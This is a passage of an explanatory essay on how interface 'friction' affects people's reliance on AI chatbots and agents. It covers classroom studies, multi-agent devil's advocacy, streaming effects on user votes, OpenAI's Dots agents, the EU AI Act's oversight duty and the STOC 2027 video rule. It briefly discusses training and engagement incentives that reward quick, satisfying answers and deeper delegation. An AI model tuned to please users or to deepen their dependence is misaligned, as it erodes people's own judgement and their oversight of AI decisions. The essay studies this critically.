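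Timing was another problem. One student found ChatWise easy to ignore once ChatGPT had supplied the answer, and in 10 of the 17 storyboards that students drew, the feedback appeared before they sent the prompt. In the chat logs, students tended to act on feedback when they were already explaining their task or reasoning, and to bypass it when they wanted complete code, a complete draft or minor changes to wording. ChatWise therefore seems to have had little influence on the requests in which students handed over the most work.

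The workshop didn't test whether anyone learned more or made better decisions. Its participants had backgrounds in AI and related subjects, so they may have been unusually interested in this kind of feedback. In an earlier field study, students using ChatWise wrote high-quality prompts more than twice as often, but a better prompt may only get them a better finished answer.

Fan and colleagues describe other designs with more direct evidence about judgement. One of them, Thinking-box, adds checkpoints to individual sentences of an AI's reply, and people who used it missed fewer distorted statements. In another study, shorter chatbot replies helped students detect faulty logic, and replies that expressed uncertainty consistently made them less likely to adopt wrong answers. These designs focus on whether an answer is sound, so the software doesn't have to decide what a person should delegate.

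### A thinking partner for a semester

Teachers can also build reflection into the assignment. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in an undergraduate statistics course with 14 students. The students first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, and finally reported how their thinking had changed. They handed in their chat logs, and part of their mark depended on how well they had used the AI.

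By the end of the semester, they felt much more confident about statistics and about using AI. But their scores on a standard critical thinking test, the Watson-Glaser, did not change significantly. Their average percentile fell from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, rose from 33 to about 37 for recognising assumptions, and stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments.

The pilot had no comparison group, and students usually become more confident about statistics while taking a statistics course. By the end, all 14 students rated their confidence in interpreting frequency distributions at the top of a three-point scale. With so few students, the pilot could also have missed a real change in critical thinking.

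Of the 442 messages in the students' chat logs, 37% described the assignment and 22% asked for general improvements, while only 12% involved higher-order thinking. These proportions hardly changed over the semester. Zahra and colleagues conclude that students mostly used the AI for validation rather than dialogue, although the instructors had presented it as a thinking partner. That isn't necessarily bad, because a student who works out an answer and then asks an AI to check it has still done the reasoning.

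### Agents that argue with each other

ChatWise and the thinking partner mostly ask people to examine their own reasoning. Xu and colleagues want the AI to supply conflicting arguments as well. In their "scaffolded cognitive friction", several AI agents defend different conclusions, and one acts as a devil's advocate. The user sees the competing evidence and must choose between the conclusions and explain why. At the foundation, two agents might each argue for a different applicant while a third argued against both.

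Many existing systems have AI agents debate but hide their disagreement by combining the results into one summary. Xu and colleagues also want the agents to differ substantially, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes and agree too easily. Their taxonomy compares this design with two others.

| Type of friction | Mental effort | Expected feeling | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
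| Poor usability, such as clutter or slow replies | Uses up attention without helping with the task | Frustration | People give up |
| "Zero friction": one fluent conclusion | Very little | False security | People surrender to the AI's answer |
| Scaffolded friction: structured disagreement | Goes into analysis | Tension and curiosity | People weigh the evidence and keep control of the decision |

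Xu and colleagues also describe AI use by how much of the decision a person delegates and how much mental conflict, or friction, the interface makes them work through. In this framework, heavy delegation can come with little friction, which they call "cognitive agency surrender", or with a lot, which they call "synergistic synthesis". In the second case, the manager could leave all the reading and calculation to the agents and still have to judge between their arguments. Older models of automation, by contrast, often assume that people think less as machines do more.

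The second dimension is less clear than the taxonomy because it treats friction as a single quantity, while in the taxonomy the type of friction also matters. Chen and Gero's four-key obstacle, for example, would count as high friction even though it did little to make people think about the topic.

The paper proposes three hypotheses for future experiments:

1. In high-stakes decisions, a devil's advocate will reduce cognitive surrender compared with AI agents that work towards a consensus. More activity in the prefrontal cortex, more varied eye movements and wider pupils will account for the effect.
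2. Friction will help up to a point. Once it exceeds a person's working memory, they will go back to deferring to the AI. That point will depend on their expertise and cognitive traits.
3. Compared with ordinary AI explanations, structured disagreement will weaken the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do. Novices will rely on the disagreement more than experts when they revise their beliefs.

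The first hypothesis compares disagreement only with another multi-agent system, not with a single chatbot or with working alone. It also measures success by effort. Xu and colleagues write that the design has failed if a person accepts an answer with one click, whether or not the answer is right. By that standard, a design could count as a success even if it made people work harder and decide worse.

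A devil's advocate that objects to everything risks leading people to abandon right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 objections will be to right answers. If the objections led people to correct 40% of the wrong answers but abandon 5% of the right ones, their accuracy would rise by 2 points and fall by 4.75. At these invented rates, the devil's advocate helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 11% of the time. A critic that objected only when it found a specific fault could do better, provided it was good at finding faults.

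Xu and colleagues would require friction in medicine, the courts, the analysis of disinformation and the supervision of physical systems. They would prohibit it in low-stakes searches, and in situations so urgent that people can't override the machine and a delay could be fatal. These rules leave hard cases, such as emergency medicine, where a doctor may be able to overrule the AI but have only seconds to decide. Xu and colleagues also warn that constant high friction could exhaust people with cognitive decline or little digital experience, and want systems to reduce it for them.

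The paper is a proposal and contains no experiment with users. Its data come from 1,223 research papers sorted by computer. Papers defending human control made up 19.1% of the sample for 2025 but only 13.1% in early 2026, when papers on autonomous AI agents reached 19.6%. Xu and colleagues call this an "agentic takeover". But the shares in each year add up to 100%, so a surge of papers on agents would reduce the share defending human control even if the number defending it had grown. The 2026 figures also stop on 9 March. The main limitation is that counting papers on a topic can't show whether frictionless products harm the people who use them.

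### Testing questions and objections

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared questions, objections and plain answers. Its 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true, for example "The television series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles." They gave a first answer, could ask for advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves in eight styles, each used for five claims.

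In one style, which they compare to devil's advocacy, the AI gave misleading arguments. For the television series, which is set in New York, it pointed out that the production company works mainly in Los Angeles and suggested the series might be filmed there.

| Style of advice | Change in accuracy after advice | Extra time compared with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Significant gain | – |
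| Step-by-step explanation | +21.6 points | 11.7 seconds |
| Facts mixed with obvious absurdities | +17.7 points | Not reported |
| Important fact distorted or left out | +13.2 points | Not reported |
| Misleading argument | Modest but significant gain | Not reported |
| Distracting context | +10.3 points, not significant | 7.3 seconds, not significant |
| Competing interpretations | Not significant | 19.4 seconds, not significant |
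| Socratic question | Not significant | 18.3 seconds |

Socratic questions made people slower but no more accurate, perhaps because the questions gave them little information to reason with. For example, people judging the claim that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS were asked how Nike and ASICS were connected. That question is little help to someone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike. The economics student, by contrast, already has the two equations needed to answer the tutor's questions. People using the question-only chatbot in Chen and Gero's experiment also had what they needed, since they were writing down opinions they could form themselves.

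The gain from misleading arguments is weak evidence that devil's advocates help. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so a person who called every claim false would have been right 65% of the time. Participants were right only 56% of the time before getting advice, so anything that made them more sceptical could have raised their scores. They also learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they could work out which advisers were unreliable and discount their advice. People who use a chatbot for real decisions seldom get such quick feedback.

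Each style was also tested on a different set of five claims, so some styles may have done better because their claims were easier to correct. Sabouri and colleagues therefore treat the study as exploratory. They cite more encouraging research in which debating with persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. The cartoon dog in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment was also a kind of AI critic. It may have succeeded partly because it barked only when a problem was detected, unlike a devil's advocate that always objects.

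People became more confident after every style of advice, including those that didn't make them significantly more accurate. Their favourite style was the one that added distracting context, not the one that helped them most. Some found this style quick and uncomplicated, although its effect on accuracy was not significant. People ranked competing interpretations and misleading arguments lowest, and many disliked advice in the form of questions. One participant wanted an adviser that just answered, with "no additional questions".

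## Why products remain frictionless, and what institutions add

A company whose chatbot questioned or delayed people who want a plain answer could lose their business. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment rated forcing functions as more complex than ordinary advice. Study modes require more work from students, who can turn them off. Yu and colleagues' participants expected AI to save far more time than it did, so a slower product takes away the time savings people came for, even if those savings were mostly imagined.

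Training can favour quick satisfaction too. Companies adjust their models partly based on which replies people prefer, and people usually judge a reply soon after reading it. The foundation manager can see that a letter is clear and complete before she knows whether the grant was a good choice or whether a hint would have taught her more.

Margondai and colleagues go further in *The Silent Cost*, arguing that the pursuit of engagement makes deeper delegation a design goal rather than a side effect. They offer no data on how companies make these decisions, and the argument fits some businesses better than others. A company that sells advertising gains when people use its product for longer, whereas one that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing behind each extra request and mainly needs subscribers to renew.

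### Streaming and waiting

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of the French government website compar:IA, provides evidence on what users reward. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for the better one. Websites like this use the votes to rank models.

Chatbots normally show their answers as the model writes them. In March 2026, compar:IA began reusing some stored answers to reduce its costs. If a model had recently answered the same prompt, compar:IA chose at random whether to show the visitor a new answer or a stored one. The developers had meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a fault made them appear almost at once. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one.

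When visitors chose between a stored answer and a new one, they picked the stored one only 22% of the time. Among 265 texts that received votes both when streamed and when shown all at once, the same text won 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once, so the wording doesn't explain the preference. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once.

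Chen and colleagues then examined 324,029 conversations in which all the answers were streamed. Busy servers slowed some answers regardless of the question, which let the researchers estimate the effect of waiting.

| | Effect on the vote | Effect on asking a second question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears at once instead of streaming | 25.8 points less likely to win | No detectable change |
| Streamed answer takes twice as long | No detectable change | 1.3 points less likely, from 23.1% |

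Most of the lost second questions came from the slowest fifth of conversations, in which people typically waited about a minute or more. Chen and colleagues analysed 4.4 million replies on a free ChatGPT service and found that slower replies also made people less likely to continue. Most of that drop was between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The evidence was unclear for first replies and for the more advanced models. Fewer questions aren't necessarily a bad sign, because a person may stop when the first answer was enough or when they have started thinking for themselves. We can't tell from the data whether people stopped for these reasons or gave up.

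Streaming may have helped because people give credit for work they can see, or because gradual text is easier to follow. Some of the penalty came from showing the answer next to one that was still being written. The stored answers were mostly replies to short, common prompts, such as asking for the capital of France, so the effect could differ for a two-page grant letter.

These results give companies a reason to show the machine working, but not to ask more effort of the user. Neither streaming nor the short pauses that made Tan and colleagues' chatbot seem more thoughtful required any effort from the reader. Votes also don't measure drawbacks that both answers share. Chen and colleagues point out that a delay that slows both models can't change which one wins. Lost practice goes unmeasured for the same reason. If two models each write the manager's whole letter, her vote shows which letter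 she prefers, but not what she would have learned by writing it.

### From answers to actions

Unlike a chatbot, which usually waits for a question, a personal agent can start work unprompted. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after limiting them to a $100 plan. Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct offer similar services.

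Users of Dots no longer have to decide to ask for help, which was the first point at which they might have chosen to think for themselves instead. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a journalist who had been sceptical of such agents, describes tapping a tab in the app and completing a simple setup, after which she started receiving useful observations without typing anything else.

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which an agent, called a Dot, takes several steps before involving its user. It detects that the user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval.

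OpenAI has kept some friction in its product. Its page *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots, agents that take on "ongoing responsibility" while important decisions stay with the user. According to Keverenge, Dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research, and users can set rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. Users always have to change passwords themselves, and they can watch a Dot's work and redirect it.

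These controls are better at preventing unwanted actions than unexamined judgements. In the demonstration, the user approves the order, but only after the software has narrowed the available meals to two. A Dot connected to the manager's email could read each application as it arrived, draft the letters and ask permission to send them. She would still make the final decision, but she could approve the letters with one click, without opening the losing applicant's budget.

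Cost and default settings had also added friction, and both are changing. OpenAI credits more efficient models for the move to the cheaper plan. At launch, Dots were off for large organisations unless an administrator enabled them. Ortiz reports that these customers can now try them at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, when OpenAI will turn them on by default.

OpenAI tests its agents on everyday tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries, according to Forlini. Such tests can show whether an agent completes a task. To find out how agents affect judgement, researchers would also have to ask people to choose for themselves and compare the results.

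### The case against imposed friction

The most obvious objection to adding friction is lost time. A one-minute step repeated ten times a day takes about 40 hours over a working year. That may be worthwhile for a doctor if it prevents one serious mistake, but not for someone who mostly asks for synonyms.

Imposed friction can also be paternalistic. Cognitive agency includes choosing which thinking to delegate, and an adult who decides not to spend an evening on a routine letter is making that choice. Margondai and colleagues would reply that the choice may result from dependence. They predict a final stage of reliance on AI, "preference inversion", in which people who can no longer manage without help experience their dependence as a preference. That is possible, but a contented user who never needed the skill would also say they prefer having help. To distinguish the two, researchers would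 need to measure what people can do without AI, and whether they would want the skill back if they could regain it easily.

Some obstacles are much harder for some people than for others. Among those Chen and Gero tested, holding down four keys is impossible for some people with limited use of their hands, a reply that disappears after 15 seconds disadvantages slow readers, and a 20-word minimum takes longest for people who type with difficulty. Someone working in a second language may have a sound opinion about the two grant applicants but struggle to write it down, so requiring written reasons would test their English as well as their judgement. These burdens follow from how the obstacles work, but measuring their size would require experiments that include the people affected.

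Friction may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that it mainly helps those who already enjoy thinking, though their evidence was thin. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, argue, by contrast, that leaving AI use in schools unstructured will widen existing gaps. They expect students who know little about a subject, or who manage their own studying poorly, to hand the most work to AI and lose the most learning. They cite the Turkish experiment among their evidence, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign in it that the harm differed between kinds of students. Neither group has shown whether adding friction or leaving AI use unstructured would lead to the larger gap.

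Finally, if one company adds a delay and its rivals don't, impatient users can switch, and the delay then protects only those who stay. In the compar:IA data, slower answers led to fewer further questions in the same conversation but had no detectable effect on whether visitors came back within a week. This offers limited reassurance, because people may be less loyal to a commercial chatbot when a faster one is easily available.

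### Letting people choose their friction

Companies could make friction optional. This would avoid most of the objections, because people who don't want the extra step would never see it. But people would have to recognise that they need it, and the Turkish students who copied answers didn't notice that they had learned less.

A default that users can change would reach more people. The foundation could set its chatbot to ask for the manager's own view first, but let her switch the setting off. Defaults work largely because many people never change them, which is also why turning Dots on by default matters.

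Friction may fail if it is too easy to ignore. Lodge and Loble describe a study by Darvishi and colleagues in which adding prompts to reflect did not stop students from relying on AI help. They contrast it with more successful studies in which the prompts were a compulsory part of the activity. The studies differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that compulsion made the difference. If it did, designers face a trade-off, because the features that make friction acceptable would also make it less effective.

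Another approach is to add friction only when the stakes are high or the person is trying to learn. This limits the lost time, but the software has to detect when either is true. "Which of these two applications is stronger?" could come from a foundation manager about to award a grant, a student doing an exercise, or someone who is curious. The foundation knows why its manager is asking, and a school or hospital would know the same about its students or staff. Institutions can also require everyone to take the same step, so nobody can avoid it by switching to a different chatbot.

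### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
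- stop the system safely.

The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include marking exams, screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. A private foundation's choice between two grant applicants is probably not among them, and a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone might use it for an important decision.

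For most systems, the duty leaves designers to decide how to keep people aware of automation bias. A company might add a warning or a training video, but neither would be evidence that users catch more errors. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This resembles a cognitive forcing function, although the second person may trust the machine as readily as the first.

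Margondai and colleagues object that rules on human oversight tend to assume people can take control when needed. Someone who has supervised an AI for years may still have the authority to overrule it but have lost the skill to do so. They propose that responsibility should pass to the human only after that person has shown they can take over. Until then, developers and the organisations using the system would share responsibility. This would make it harder to blame a nominal supervisor for a machine's mistake, but someone would have to pay for regular tests and practice.

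The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and exams, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, it is too early for evidence on whether the duty reduces overreliance.

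### Guidance for schools

Guidance for schools mostly tries to direct students' use of AI rather than prevent it. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, which Lodge and Loble cite, warns that AI can produce "false mastery" by cutting short the effort that lasting learning requires. In a report for an Australian education network, Lodge and Loble distinguish beneficial offloading, such as having AI check the grammar of a history essay, from detrimental offloading, such as having it write the essay.

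They recommend that teachers show students which tasks to hand over to AI, build prompts for reflection into lessons, and teach critical thinking within each subject. They also want teachers to help choose the AI tools, and Australia to move faster in adopting its draft design standards for educational AI.

The best support for this advice is a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues with 240 students. One group learned to leave brainstorming and grammar to AI and to do the analysis and evaluation themselves. Their critical thinking improved more than that of the comparison groups. But the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start.

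It also shows how hard it is to decide what students should hand over to AI. The successful method treated brainstorming as a lower-order task, yet Lodge and Loble list generating ideas among the things students lose when AI writes an essay. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people had more original ideas when they started without AI. A teacher might reasonably let students brainstorm with AI in a lesson on weighing evidence, but not in one on developing a thesis.

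Lodge and Loble also dismiss evidence of benefits too quickly. They argue that studies reporting benefits measured only performance with support, but the experiments in Contractor and Reyes's survey tested everyone without AI and still showed an average gain. The advice to structure students' use of AI doesn't depend on Lodge and Loble's claim, since some uses clearly teach more than others. Researchers have tested several of the recommended teaching methods, but testing the guidance itself would require comparing schools that follow it with schools that don't.

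### Examinations without AI

An exam without AI gives students a reason not to copy answers during the term, though it can't stop them. In the earlier example, the student's own essay is worth 4 to her and takes 3 of effort, while the AI's essay is worth 5. If she values the knowledge she gains from writing at 3, writing the essay herself is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, which is less than 5, so she uses the AI. If that knowledge will also earn her exam marks worth 2, writing it herself is worth 6, so she writes it.

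That reasoning is plausible but mostly untested. Many experiments have included exams without AI, but usually to measure learning, so every group took one. To learn whether such exams change how students study, researchers would have to assign some classes an exam without AI and others an exam or project that allows it, then later give both groups the same test without AI.

These exams can also impose the burdens that critics of friction worry about. A student with a disability may need AI to produce written work, and a blanket ban would take it away. A student writing in a second language may understand the subject but lose marks for expression. Schools can make exceptions, or examine some students orally, but then they have to decide which kinds of help don't replace the skill being tested.

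### Explaining a paper on video

Researchers face a similar problem with their own work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each paper must come with a video in which an author explains the work. An author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

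The rules therefore let people delegate the writing, and even the proof, as long as one of them can explain the result. The foundation could similarly have the manager present her choice to the board without the letter in front of her. She could still use the chatbot, but she would have to understand its three reasons well enough to answer questions about them.

Nobody has yet evaluated the STOC rules. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as it used to receive. This increase doesn't show that the rules failed, because AI has made papers easier to produce and there might have been even more submissions without the limit. A better test would be whether authors who had to make a video can answer questions about their papers better than authors at a similar conference that didn't require one. An author can fake a recorded video more easily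 than a conversation, by reading out an explanation that an AI wrote.
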